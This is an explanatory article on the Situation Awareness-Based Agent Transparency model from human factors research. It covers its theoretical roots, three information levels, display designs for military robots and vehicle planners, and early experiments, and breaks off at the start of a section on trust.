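# The Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency (SAT) Model

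## Why operators need to see into an agent, and the theories behind the model

The Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency (SAT) model is a framework from human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, for deciding what an intelligent agent should show the person who works with it. In a 2014 US Army Research Laboratory technical report, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues sorted this information into three levels: what the agent is doing and trying to achieve, why it is doing so, and what it expects to happen.

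Jessie Chen, the first author, and three of her five co-authors worked at the laboratory's Human Research and Engineering Directorate, and the other two at the University of Central Florida. The Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored the work through its Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative, a programme of seven projects. Chen and her co-authors took their worked examples from two systems then under development in that programme, a robot that accompanies an infantry squad and a planner for several unmanned vehicles. This is why the early experiments had participants direct or watch over simulated military units.

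### The operator's problem

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew kept following it without intervening. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines, contrasts this case with one in which paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

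An agent, in this research, is software or a robot that pursues goals and chooses actions with some independence from its operator. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, lists four characteristics. An agent runs for a significant time without human intervention, communicates with people or other agents, senses and reacts to its surroundings, and acts in anticipation of future events. Agents range from devices as simple as a thermostat to systems that learn and change as they operate, whose actions an operator cannot directly predict.

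The operator of such a system usually leaves the steering to the agent. Under this arrangement, called supervisory control, the operator monitors the agent, receives feedback from it and tells it what to do next. Armed forces would like one operator to supervise several unmanned vehicles this way, which requires fewer people but demands more of each operator's attention. Bhaskara lists the likely problems: the operator loses track of the situation, relies too heavily on the agent, or loses the skill to do the job by hand.

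In mixed-initiative work, the human and the agent make decisions together, and the agent may sometimes take the lead. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes a range of such arrangements. At the lowest level, the agent only reports critical information or asks for clarification. At a higher level, it takes over under conditions its designers set beforehand, such as when the operator is overloaded or too slow to react, and returns control once the subtask is complete. At the highest level, it compares its own capabilities with the operator's before taking over. The human often makes the final decision, especially in combat.

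An operator needs information to use that final say well. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe an agent that plans around three constraints. The operator knows from an intelligence report, which the agent can't access, that one of the three no longer matters. If the agent displays its constraints, the operator can tell it to drop that one and plan again, but if it displays only the plan, the operator may never realise that a better one exists. A fault alarm would not help, because the agent has not malfunctioned.

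Chen and colleagues based the SAT model mainly on three existing theories: what people know about a changing situation, how an agent selects its actions, and trust in machines. Seven years later, Chen's briefing *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) named the same three theories.

### Situation awareness

Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness (SA) divides a person's knowledge of a changing environment into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what they will do next. For example, a driver on a residential street perceives a ball rolling out between two parked cars, comprehends that a child is probably playing nearby, and projects that the child will run after the ball in the next second or two. Each level depends on the one before it, since a driver who misses the ball has nothing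 to interpret. Comprehension also depends on the person's goals, so the same ball means much less to somebody reading on a balcony.

Now suppose that an automated system is driving and the car slows down. The system may have detected the ball, or it may be braking for a shadow and will speed up again as the child appears. The person in the driving seat now needs to know something about the system as well as the street. Chen and colleagues took Endsley's idea of listing what a person has to know at each level and applied it to the agent's task, logic and predicted outcomes. Critics later questioned how well the idea fits this use.

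Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, associate higher SA with better operator performance and fewer errors, although they add that military testers have no single standard way to measure it. The most important method for the SAT experiments is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). An experimenter freezes a simulation at randomly chosen moments and asks the participant about the situation at that moment. In the driving example, the experimenter might ask what was on the road, why it mattered and what was about to happen, with one question for each of Endsley's levels.

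Freezing the task to ask questions is harder than asking them afterwards, but the reference page *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* justifies it on the grounds that people later forget, reconstruct what they must have known and over-generalise. Interruptions could change the behaviour under study, so Endsley tested for this in two studies in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* and concluded that the questions did not intrude. A SAGAT score measures only what a participant knows. Experimenters need to measure performance separately, because a participant can know what an agent is doing and still make a poor decision about it.

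Researchers who tested the SAT model often report effect sizes as eta squared (η²), the share of the total variation in a measure that is associated with the difference between conditions. A value of .06, for example, means that the choice of display accounts for 6 percent of the variation in participants' scores. By a common rule of thumb in psychology, values near .01 are small, those near .06 are medium, and those near .14 or above are large.

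### Beliefs, desires and intentions

To specify what a display should show about an agent, a designer needs some account of how the agent works. Chen and colleagues drew on *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995), which describes software built around beliefs, desires and intentions. These are components of a program, despite their psychological names. Beliefs are the program's stored information about the likely state of the world, which a programmer can implement as a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. Desires are its objectives, with their priorities or payoffs. It can have many desires at once, and they can conflict. Intentions are the course of action it has currently selected.

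Rao and Georgeff use air traffic to explain why an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions. A system has to land one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while making the most of the runway, and it may not be able to do all of this. Wind affects every arrival time, but the system receives wind readings only from some aircraft, at some places and times. It therefore needs beliefs that it updates as readings come in, and desires that it can compare its options against.

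With those two components alone, the system could use classical decision theory to calculate the expected payoff of each option and choose the best. But the wind can change during or after the calculation. A program that recalculates at every change may still be calculating when it should be acting, while one that never recalculates may carry out a plan that no longer makes sense. In Rao and Georgeff's solution, the program stores the chosen plan as an intention and reconsiders it only when something significant happens. It runs in a loop, in which it reads new events, generates options, adds the ones it selects to its intentions and performs any action that is due. Then it takes in further events from outside and discards goals it has achieved or can no longer achieve.

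Designers choose how easily an agent abandons a plan. A blindly committed agent rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and drops a plan if they require it, while an open-minded agent will also drop one because its desires have changed. Rao and Georgeff's system, OASIS, was then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents, one for each arriving aircraft and several for shared jobs such as modelling the wind. The agent that set the landing order was single-minded. It kept to an order until all the aircraft had landed or it believed the next aircraft could not meet its assigned time, so a change in the wind alone did not make it work out a new order.

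This makes it hard for an observer to tell what an agent believes from its actions alone. If the wind shifts and the landing order stays the same, the agent may have missed the shift, or it may have registered it and found the order still workable. A controller should step in only in the first case, and so needs access to the agent's beliefs as well as its actions. Rao and Georgeff observed that identifiable beliefs, desires and intentions are useful when a system has to communicate with humans. The SAT model relies on this, because a display can show an agent's goals and reasons only if its designers can get them out of the program.

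### Trust that matches the agent

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve a goal in a situation where the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust influences reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not determine it. An operator may trust an agent and still not use it because there is too little time or because switching it on takes too much effort. In experiments, questionnaires measure trust and counts of accepted and rejected proposals measure reliance, so one measure can change without the other.

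Lee and See, following earlier work by Lee and Neville Moray, say that trust in automation should rest on its purpose, process and performance. Purpose is why the designers made the automation, and whether the operator is using it as they intended. Process is how it operates, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Performance is what it does and has done, including how reliable it is. Chen and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an unmanned vehicle. Its operator should know that the vehicle is there to detect threats along a route (purpose), whether its algorithm only monitors an area or also identifies threats within a certain distance (process), and that it tends to be unreliable in one kind of terrain but marks threats accurately with a laser pointer (performance).

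The meaning of "purpose" shifts slightly in that example. Lee and See use it for the reason a machine was developed, which stays the same over its working life, whereas Chen and colleagues refer to the vehicle's *current* purpose, which can change between missions. The change seems reasonable for agents that pursue goals, but it means that a training course or manual cannot supply all the information, and some of it has to appear on the display during the task.

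Trust is fragile when it rests only on knowledge of performance. An operator who has only watched the vehicle succeed cannot predict on which terrain it will fail, but one who understands how its sensors work may be able to guess. Lee and See therefore argue that displays should help people use one kind of knowledge to infer another.

Trust calibration is the match between how much an operator trusts an agent and how reliable the agent is. Overtrust leads to misuse, in which the operator relies on the agent when it is unreliable, while distrust leads to disuse, in which the operator rejects sound help. Lee and See add that trust should also be specific. For example, if a vehicle almost always succeeds on roads but often fails on rough ground, an operator who trusts it moderately everywhere may be right on average but will trust it too little on roads and too much on rough ground.

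Complacency means accepting an agent's output without checking it adequately. It can lead operators to overlook a problem because the automation raised no alarm, or to follow its advice despite signs that the advice is wrong. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues list high reliability, inexperience and heavy workload among the conditions that encourage complacency. Making an agent more reliable may therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. Complacency is also hard to predict from a person's general attitude. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which, when reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4 percent of automation failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7 percent. One possible explanation, which Lee and See say needs more study, is that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are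 using.

Chen and colleagues turned these ideas into a scheme for classifying an operator's decisions in the terms of signal detection theory, a standard way to score yes-or-no judgements.

| Agent's proposal | Operator's response | Classification | Signal detection term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Accepts it | Proper use | Hit |
| Correct | Overrides it or adjusts it wrongly | Disuse | Miss |
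| Wrong | Overrides it and adjusts it correctly | Proper disuse | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse | False alarm |
| Wrong | Overrides it but adjusts it wrongly | Error | Error |

Any test of transparency needs to measure both proper use and proper disuse. If an agent is right in eight cases out of ten, an operator who accepts everything makes the right decision eight times. That operator has a perfect rate of proper use and a proper disuse rate of zero. Chen and colleagues also classify both proper use and proper disuse as calibrated trust, but a single decision is weak evidence of an operator's attitude, because the operator may have guessed well.

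They expected a transparent interface to improve trust calibration, which would improve decisions about when to use the agent and, in turn, performance. They did not expect trust always to rise. If a display showed that an agent was unreliable, a fall in the operator's trust would count as a success. The link from information to calibrated trust was the least understood. Five years later, *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) still described research on the psychological processes behind calibration as rather scarce.

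Lee proposed in 2012 that a system should show its purpose, process and performance, along with their history, in a form simple enough not to overwhelm the operator. Chen and colleagues adopted this proposal and organised the information by level.

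## The 2014 model and its three levels

Chen and colleagues defined agent transparency as how well an interface lets an operator comprehend an agent's "intent, performance, future plans, and reasoning process". Transparency in this sense depends on both the display and the person reading it. An engineer may be able to trace every step of a simple route planner, but the planner is not transparent to an operator who sees only a dot moving across a map.

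The 2014 definition is difficult to apply in experiments because experimenters can choose which items appear on a screen but have to measure separately whether participants understood them. In the experiments that followed, a "more transparent" display was one that showed more information. Whether it was also more transparent by the 2014 definition depended on how well participants understood that information.

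Earlier researchers had described transparent automation by four properties, and Chen and colleagues wanted interfaces to have all of them. Observability means the operator and the automation share a frame of reference. Broadening means the operator can compare several solutions by asking what would happen under each. Directability means the operator can change the automation's assumptions and guide its problem solving. Adaptability means committing resources gradually and keeping room to change course. The three levels of the SAT model consist of information, so they help mainly with observability and broadening. They don't let the operator direct the agent, so a designer has to add controls for that separately.

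### Level 1: what the agent is doing

Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Chen and colleagues placed Lee's purpose, process and performance in this level. The display shows the agent's current goal, its planning and progress, and how well it is performing.

The usual technique is to draw a route over a map. In FLEX-IT, a prototype interface for controlling unmanned vehicles, a possible route appears as a dashed line and becomes solid once the operator confirms the plan. The operator can therefore tell a possible route from one a vehicle will follow.

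Level 1 also includes readings such as fuel and speed. Kilgore and Voshell (2014), in *Increasing the Transparency of Unmanned Systems*, recommend showing such readings with their normal range, critical limits and rate of change. An engine temperature of 280 degrees may be harmless if it is steady but alarming if it is rising rapidly. Chen and colleagues suggested similar displays for the multi-vehicle planner, such as a dial with a red zone for excessive engine speed and a gauge showing remaining fuel as a share of the full tank.

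For the squad robot, Level 1 was also meant to help a soldier check that the robot had understood an order. The robot breaks the order down into a list of tasks and displays the list. If it has misunderstood, the soldier can spot the wrong task early. As long as the list matches what the soldier intended, the soldier only has to monitor progress.

### Level 2: why the agent is doing it

Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints and affordances it considers when planning. An affordance is an opportunity in the agent's surroundings, such as a sheltered path. For displays at this level, Chen and colleagues list resource limits, feasibility, risk, trade-offs between alternatives and the agent's past performance.

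*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), a later catalogue of displays for the model, gives the example of a phone navigation app that reports a slowdown ahead and suggests a faster route. The driver learns the reason for the change but usually can't see how the app weighed the alternatives.

An operator can see on a map why a route bends around a no-fly zone, but a map is much less useful when the plan depends on a vehicle's speed or equipment. Kilgore and Voshell, who were designing displays for mixed teams of air and sea vehicles, describe a planner that sends a distant vehicle to a target even though others are much closer. To find out why, an operator with an ordinary display has to click on each vehicle, read its speed and sensors, and remember these details while comparing them.

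Their alternative is to vary the size and opacity of the vehicle icons. A larger icon marks a vehicle that can reach the target sooner, and a more solid one marks a vehicle whose sensors suit the task better. The nearest vehicle might appear large but faint because its sensors don't suit the task. The operator can compare the whole team at once. The idea comes from ecological interface design, which turns abstract quantities into visible features so that people can perceive them directly instead of working them out.

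A designer needs to give each visual feature one consistent meaning, which Chen and colleagues did not quite do across their examples. In their general advice, a larger icon means an earlier arrival, and opacity shows a vehicle's suitability. In their suggestions for the multi-vehicle planner, a larger icon means a better overall fit with the plan, and their ideas for the squad robot include using opacity to represent uncertainty. An operator trained on one of these displays could easily misread another.

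Kilgore and Voshell propose showing fuel as a grid of squares that represents a full tank. Shaded blocks show how much fuel each leg of the mission will use, dark grey squares show the expected reserve, and a red line marks the minimum that safety rules require. When the operator considers an extra task, the fuel it would use appears as a new block, and any squares that cut into the minimum reserve turn red. The operator can then change the altitude or speed of a leg and see whether this saves enough fuel to make the extra task safe.

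Chen and colleagues placed this grid at Level 2 because it helps explain why an agent chose one vehicle over another. But the grid also forecasts how much fuel will be left. Cha and colleagues put a similar battery display for drones at Level 3. The display shades the area a drone has enough charge to cover. A yellow line shows that the drone can reach its next waypoint but not return to base, and a red line shows that it cannot reach the waypoint. Critics later discussed such overlaps between the levels.

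Level 2 information can also explain what a vehicle is doing while the operator has no contact with it. After losing communications, some vehicles keep the same heading and altitude indefinitely, while others soon turn towards an emergency landing site. Kilgore and Voshell point out that an ordinary display shows at most where and when contact was lost, so the operator must remember how that vehicle will respond. In the version that Chen and colleagues adopted, a red X marks the break, and lines show where the vehicle was going, the route it is programmed to follow without contact, and where it will head once contact returns.

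Trade-offs are harder to draw because they depend on how much the agent values each objective. Cha and colleagues describe a set of interfaces by Shaikh and Goodrich in which a user tells a robot how much weight to give to planning its path "quickly", "stealthily" or "safely". In one version, three sliders always add up to 100, so raising one lowers the others. In another, users mix the three objectives like paints on a palette, and they found this version the most appealing and easiest to use. These interfaces show the agent's priorities and let the user change them, which brings back the directability that the three levels leave out.

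Chen and colleagues also wanted the squad robot to report gaps in its own information. If the robot lacks information about which parts of an area would protect it from enemy fire, it should tell the operator. Their planned map therefore had icons for hazards, affordances and "needs". For example, a blue cell tower meant the robot needed more information about signal strength.

Kilgore and Voshell presented their displays as design concepts and were still working on a formal evaluation. The general approach had better support. In a 2007 study by Jamieson, summarised by Cha and colleagues, operators of a petrochemical process performed better and diagnosed faults better with an ecological display than with the display then in use. This is a reason to expect the icons and fuel grid to help, but the result may not carry over from a plant with fixed equipment to a team of vehicles moving through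 changing surroundings.

### Level 3: what the agent expects to happen

Level 3 covers the consequences the agent predicts, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty of those predictions. Chen and colleagues also include the agent's limitations, its reliability and, again, its past performance. Their proposals include a timeline with a row for each vehicle and larger marks for longer tasks. An operator could use it to check when each vehicle will be free and whether the plan will finish in time.

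The 2014 SAT paper suggests drawing wide margins around a vehicle's projected path to show uncertainty about its movements. It credits the technique to de Visser, Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents*, who wanted displays to make a system look as trustworthy as it is. A thin line can suggest more precision than the agent has. With a margin, the operator can see how far the vehicle might depart from its plan, and whether that could bring it near a hazard.

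De Visser and colleagues also designed an icon that combines five kinds of evidence about risk and trust. Chen and colleagues objected that operators would have to learn many combinations, and that two icons with different meanings might differ in only one small detail. They had fewer reservations about a colour-coded list of the information behind a plan, which marks reliable sources green, partly reliable ones yellow and poor ones red. An old weather report, for instance, could make a plan unsafe even if the planner's calculations were correct. In an experiment by Rovira and colleagues, the performance of participants who had this kind of information fell less under heavy demands than that of participants whose decision aid lacked it.

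Probabilities pose a particular problem because people judge extreme values badly. A rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1 and cuts the expected failures from five in a hundred to one. Wording also affects decisions, because people tend to take risks when they think about a choice in terms of losses and to prefer the safe option when they think about it in terms of success.

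From this research, Chen and colleagues drew four pieces of advice:

- Consider ranges or confidence limits instead of numerical probabilities.
- Use graphics when operators need to compare how uncertain several things are.
- In military settings, describe outcomes as chances of mission success instead of possible failure.
- Train operators to interpret predictions, especially very high and very low values.

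Their list of Level 3 information includes the probability of success with a confidence interval, so they evidently did not intend to ban all numbers. Describing outcomes as successes, as they advise, also leaves the underlying bias in place. This wording pushes operators towards caution, which may suit many missions but could be a mistake when waiting is dangerous.

The evidence for graphics is encouraging but comes from fairly narrow tasks. In an air traffic study by Bass and colleagues, colours and symbols for uncertainty worked better than the automation's single probability estimate, even when the estimate came with the logic behind it. Adding a projected path did not significantly improve accuracy. Cha and colleagues describe an experiment by Finger and Bisantz in which participants judged whether an icon was hostile or friendly. They did better when a blurred image alone showed the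 uncertainty than when the display also gave a probability. Neither study shows that operators would choose better between two complex plans.

### A supply robot with two routes

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes an imagined soldier whose robot reports that mortar fire has recently hit the path ahead and that a rock ledge protects another path. The soldier leads the squad along the protected path. The example below adapts this scene using invented details and figures.

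At 13:50, a robot carrying medical supplies stops at a fork. It has to reach the squad by 14:30. The north route is 1.2 kilometres long and runs over open ground. The south route is 1.8 kilometres long and crosses a stream.

| Level | Question | Message on the display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | What is the robot doing? | "Goal: reach rally point by 14:30. Battery: 60%. Plan: take south route." |
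| 2 | Why? | "North route is shorter, but mortar fire hit it at 13:10. Rock ledge shelters south route. Priority: safety over speed. Stream depth unknown." |
| 3 | What will happen? | "South route: arrive 14:15–14:40, battery 25–35%, cargo very likely to arrive intact. North route: arrive 14:05–14:10, battery about 40%, cargo less likely to arrive intact." |

With the Level 1 message, the operator can check that the robot has the right destination and deadline. If the squad has moved, the operator can send the new position. But the robot has chosen the longer route, and the operator can't tell from this message whether it has a good reason or has made a mistake.

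The Level 2 message gives the reason, which the operator can compare with what the squad knows. If a casualty needs the supplies urgently, the operator can tell the robot to put speed first. If a soldier waded through the stream that morning, the operator can supply the missing depth. Without this message, the operator and the soldier might not think to mention the depth.

The Level 3 message shows that the robot may be ten minutes late if it takes the south route, because the deadline falls within the range of arrival times. The operator can accept the delay and warn the medic, or choose the north route and take the greater risk. The Level 2 explanation also helps the operator interpret the forecast. An operator who knows that the stream is shallow can expect the robot to arrive well before 14:40.

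### How the model departs from Endsley's

Endsley's levels describe what a person knows about a situation, while the SAT levels describe what an interface should provide about an agent. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Level 1 information supports the operator's perception of the agent's actions, Level 2 supports comprehension of its behaviour, and Level 3 supports projection of future outcomes. But the operator's knowledge does not depend only on the display, since they may overlook a message or may have worked with the robot long enough to guess its reasons without one.

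Endsley's levels also build on each other, whereas Chen and colleagues treat theirs as different aspects of transparency and say an operator may not need all of them. Their example is an operator in a hurry, who may be able to make a good enough decision from the agent's proposed action (Level 1) and its projected outcome (Level 3).

Suppose the squad comes under fire just as the robot reaches the fork. The operator could read "south route, arrive 14:15–14:40" and approve the plan within seconds, but would not see that the robot has put safety before speed, or that its warning about the north route comes from a report 40 minutes old. Leaving out Level 2 therefore makes most sense when the operator already has good grounds for trusting the agent's reasoning in that kind of situation.

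By 2018, Chen and her co-authors were calling the levels "independent", a stronger claim than the original one that an operator may not need all of them. A designer can display one level without another, but the levels' contents depend on each other, because the robot uses the same information about mortar fire and the stream both to choose a route and to predict what will happen on it.

The first experiments on the squad robot and the planner added information in order, from Level 1 to Level 2 to Level 3. They had no condition with Levels 1 and 3 alone, so they did not test the hurried operator's display. Any benefit from adding Level 3 was measured in people who could already see the agent's reasoning.

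### The usage matrix in numbers

An example with invented numbers illustrates the scheme that Chen and colleagues used to classify an operator's decisions. An agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. The operator accepts 63 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. The operator overrides the other 18 wrong ones, correcting 15 well and 3 badly.

| Recommendation and response | Count | Rate | Usage | Signal detection term |
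| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, accepted | 63 | 63/70 = 90% | Proper use | Hit |
| Right, overridden | 7 | 7/70 = 10% | Disuse | Miss |
| Wrong, accepted | 12 | 12/30 = 40% | Misuse | False alarm |
| Wrong, overridden and corrected well | 15 | 15/30 = 50% | Proper disuse | Correct rejection |
| Wrong, overridden and corrected badly | 3 | 3/30 = 10% | Error | Error |

The operator makes the right decision 78 times (63 + 15), compared with 70 for somebody who accepts every recommendation. However, the operator still accepts two in every five wrong recommendations. The total number of acceptances hides this problem. The operator's trust might look well calibrated because the operator accepts 75 recommendations, close to the 70 that are correct.

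Signal detection theory also offers a measure of how well the operator tells right recommendations from wrong ones, although Chen and colleagues borrowed only its terms. The measure, called d′ ("d-prime"), converts the hit rate and the false alarm rate into positions on a normal curve, written as z, and subtracts one from the other:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) = z(0.90) − z(0.40) = 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53

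A d′ of zero means the operator is as likely to accept a wrong recommendation as a right one. Suppose a new display halves misuse, from 12 cases to 6. If the operator still accepts 63 of the right recommendations, d′ rises to about 2.12, and the display has helped the operator tell good advice from bad. If the operator accepts only 53 of them, d′ stays at about 1.54, and the operator has only become more suspicious.

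If both operators still correct five in every six of the wrong recommendations they override, the more discerning one makes the right decision 83 times. The more suspicious one does so 73 times, fewer than before the new display. An experimenter who counted only misuse would rate the two displays equally.

The matrix simplifies some of these decisions by treating every override of a right recommendation as a change to something worse. It has no separate cell for an operator who chooses an equally good plan, which the operator may prefer for reasons the agent does not know.

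It also leaves out how the operator reached the decision. Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means taking no precautions while it is silent. Chen and colleagues adapted both terms to agents that give advice. In their usage, compliance means following the agent's proposal, and reliance depends on how many sources the operator consults. An operator who looks only at the agent's display has high reliance, even if they reject most of its proposals.

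The matrix records compliance but not reliance. In each of the 12 cases of misuse, the operator may have read the intelligence reports and agreed with the agent, or may never have opened them. Only the second is complacency, and to tell the two apart, an experimenter needs to record what participants looked at before they decided.

### What the model predicts

Chen and colleagues predicted that a transparent interface would produce high rates of proper use and proper disuse, and much lower rates of disuse, misuse and error. They expected these gains to come from better calibrated trust, which means less trust when the agent is unreliable.

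A higher average score on a trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence for the model. To test calibration, an experimenter has to vary the agent's reliability, or at least include some wrong recommendations and check how participants respond to them. A year later, Boyce and colleagues began their first squad robot experiment with the simpler hypothesis that more transparency would raise trust. Chen co-authored both reports, but the later hypothesis follows from the earlier one only if the agent deserves more trust than people initially give it.

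Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with transparency, because more information takes more effort to read. They thought designers could offset part of the increase. An agent that calculates the chances of success saves the operator from estimating them, and a single integrated display takes less effort to use than several separate ones. Whether these reductions outweigh the extra reading depends on the task. Level 3 may help a good deal if the operator would otherwise work out arrival times by hand, but very little if the operator only has to watch a robot follow a path.

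Early results elsewhere were mixed. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* cites a study by Helldin and colleagues in which people identified targets with the help of an automated classifier. Information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved their trust and accuracy but slowed their decisions and increased their workload. An experiment with the multi-vehicle planner found no such slowdown or increase in workload.

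The 2014 report contained no experiment of its own. Chen and colleagues asked researchers to compare transparent displays directly while measuring workload. They also wanted tests in several domains, since a display that helps an operator at a desk choose between plans might not help a soldier on patrol.

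## The squad robot display and its first experiments

The squad robot from the 2014 report is called the Autonomous Squad Member (ASM). The experiments only simulated it, as a small ground robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot and finds its own way to a rally point. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the robot uses what it senses around it, the results of its past actions, its current resources and what its human teammates seem to be doing to rank its motivators. These can conflict, such as completing the mission and staying able to pursue later goals. The robot then picks an action, such as moving forward, going round an obstacle or seeking cover, and predicts how that action will affect its resources.

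A soldier watching for enemies can spare only a few seconds for a robot's screen. The display therefore had to make the robot's plan, reasons and predictions readable at a glance.

### The software behind the robot

In *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues (2015) describe the decision software they were developing for the robot. An agent capable of goal reasoning can change its goals as well as how it pursues them. A robot in an infantry squad needs this ability because soldiers who come under fire will run for cover without stopping to enter new orders.

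The program loops through five components. In the demonstration, three soldiers are investigating a route when someone fires towards them, and one calls out "Man down".

1. The language interpreter turns the words into facts, in this case that the robot has an injured teammate.
2. The explanation generator looks for events that could account for the facts. It finds two possibilities: somebody has just been shot, or somebody was already injured and the soldier is only now mentioning it.
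3. The plan recogniser compares the soldiers' actions with a library of known plans and infers their goals.
4. The goal selector chooses a goal for the robot that fits in with the squad's goals.
5. The plan generator works out a series of actions, and does so again if the goal changes or an unexpected event makes the plan unworkable.

The plan recogniser did not immediately detect that the soldiers' goals had changed. After further observations, including one soldier taking up a defensive position by a tree, it correctly inferred that two of them were responding to a sniper. During such a delay, the robot's information about its squad is out of date, and soldiers can allow for this only if they can see that information.

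Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite this work when they describe how the robot ranks its motivators, but in 2015 the software could not yet rank them. The goal selector was unfinished and kept the robot's goal fixed, and the paper describes no method for weighing one motivator against another. Gillespie and colleagues also left formal testing for later. The first display experiment did not need this software, because its robot was an icon that moved along a predefined path.

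### What the display showed

In *Displaying Information To Support Transparency For Autonomous Platforms*, Selkowitz, Larios and colleagues (2017) illustrate three design techniques with the ASM's displays: ecological interface design, which Kilgore and Voshell had also used; integrated displays, which put related information in one place; and pre-attentive cuing, which relies on features such as colour that people notice without searching for them.

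The main result was an "at a glance" module in the upper left corner of the screen. It contains icons for the robot's plan, its motivator and its projected outcome, roughly one for each level of the SAT model. The designers had tried out the icons with users beforehand. At an obstacle, for example, the icons might show a soldier that the robot is going round it, its priority is to save time, and the detour will drain the battery.

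The rest of the screen shows the robot's location, goal and resources, along with icons for what it has detected nearby. It also shows what the robot perceives the squad to be doing, so soldiers can check whether it has understood their actions. If the squad has taken cover but the display shows it still moving, the robot's next action is likely to be wrong. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues call this element an initial step towards bidirectional transparency, in which human and agent each make their goals and reasoning known to the other.

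In the later experiments, Selkowitz and colleagues compared four versions of the display. Each version after the first kept everything from the previous one and added something.

| Display | Information added |
| --- | --- |
| SAT 1 | The robot's location, goal, planned action and resources; what it perceives in its surroundings; what it perceives the squad to be doing |
| SAT 1+2 | The main motivator behind its actions and plans, such as time or resources |
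| SAT 1+2+3 | Its predictions, including the resources it will use and the time it will take to reach its destination |
| SAT 1+2+3+U | Auras around the icons for its surroundings, to mark uncertain information |

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues also list the "current highest influence on its reasoning" under SAT 1, although it sounds more like Level 2.

All four versions showed the perceived squad activity, so comparing them cannot show whether it helped. The auras covered only part of what the 2014 model means by uncertainty. They marked uncertainty about what the robot had detected, while the model's third level mainly covers uncertainty about predictions. For example, a participant could see that the robot had not reliably identified something, but not how late the robot might arrive.

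### The first experiment

Boyce and colleagues tested three versions of an earlier display. They randomly assigned 45 college students, with an average age of 21, to three groups of 15. After about 45 minutes of training, each student watched the robot's icon travel through six scenarios and answered questions along the way.

Group 1 saw icons for four resources: perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications. The icons turned green, yellow or red as the robot's condition changed. Group 2 also saw coloured zones on the map for shelling, communications and terrain. For example, a red shelling zone meant possible enemy fire, while a green one meant possible fire support from friendly units. Group 3 saw all of this, plus a second set of icons that predicted the state of each resource at the end of the route. For group 3, the opacity of each zone also showed whether the information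 about it was certain.

"Reasoning" therefore meant something different in this display than in later ones. Group 2 saw the hazards and opportunities that might affect the robot, but not which of its priorities came first. Later displays instead added a motivator, which showed the robot's top priority. Both kinds of information count as Level 2 in the SAT model, but someone who knows there is rough ground ahead may still not know whether the robot will put speed or safety first.

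Each of the eight questions came up 18 times. The main comparison of all three groups used four of them. The display had a statistically significant effect on the answers to these four questions taken together, but the average scores were similar, at 78.2 percent in group 1, 78.4 percent in group 2 and 76.0 percent in group 3.

These results are compatible because the statistical test covers the pattern of answers as well as their overall level. Group 1 was best at identifying which resources were green, scoring 92 percent compared with 86 and 87 percent for the other two groups. Group 2 was best at identifying which resources had fallen most recently, scoring 87 percent compared with 79 and 76 percent. But none of the follow-up comparisons between groups was significant. Boyce and colleagues counted the result as partial support for their hypothesis that awareness would rise with each level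 of information, although the averages show little sign of such a rise.

The extra information made the most obvious difference when students were asked why a resource had fallen. Group 1 scored 31 percent, group 2 scored 86 percent and group 3 scored 79 percent. Boyce and colleagues left this question out of the main comparison because group 1's display did not contain the answer, and they thought it unfair to expect those students to reply "I don't know".

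That was reasonable, but it shows a problem with any experiment of this kind. A question whose answer appears only on the fuller display mostly tests whether people can read that display, but if the answer appears on every display, the extra information has little chance to help.

The experiment was also a poor test of Level 3, because none of the eight questions directly required students to predict anything. The closest one was about which resource was the robot's least concern. Groups 2 and 3 did not differ significantly on the six questions that Boyce and colleagues used to compare them.

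Afterwards, the students said which parts of the display they found useful. In group 2, 11 of the 15 named the zones. In group 3, which had the same zones, only 3 named them and 12 named the icons for current resources. Nobody in group 3 named the predictions or the marks for uncertainty. Boyce and colleagues thought these students had returned to using the most basic display, and mentioned similar behaviour in a route-planning study from their laboratory. The fuller screen may have been too crowded, or the students may have ignored the predictions because they didn't need them to answer the questions.

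### Trust without better awareness

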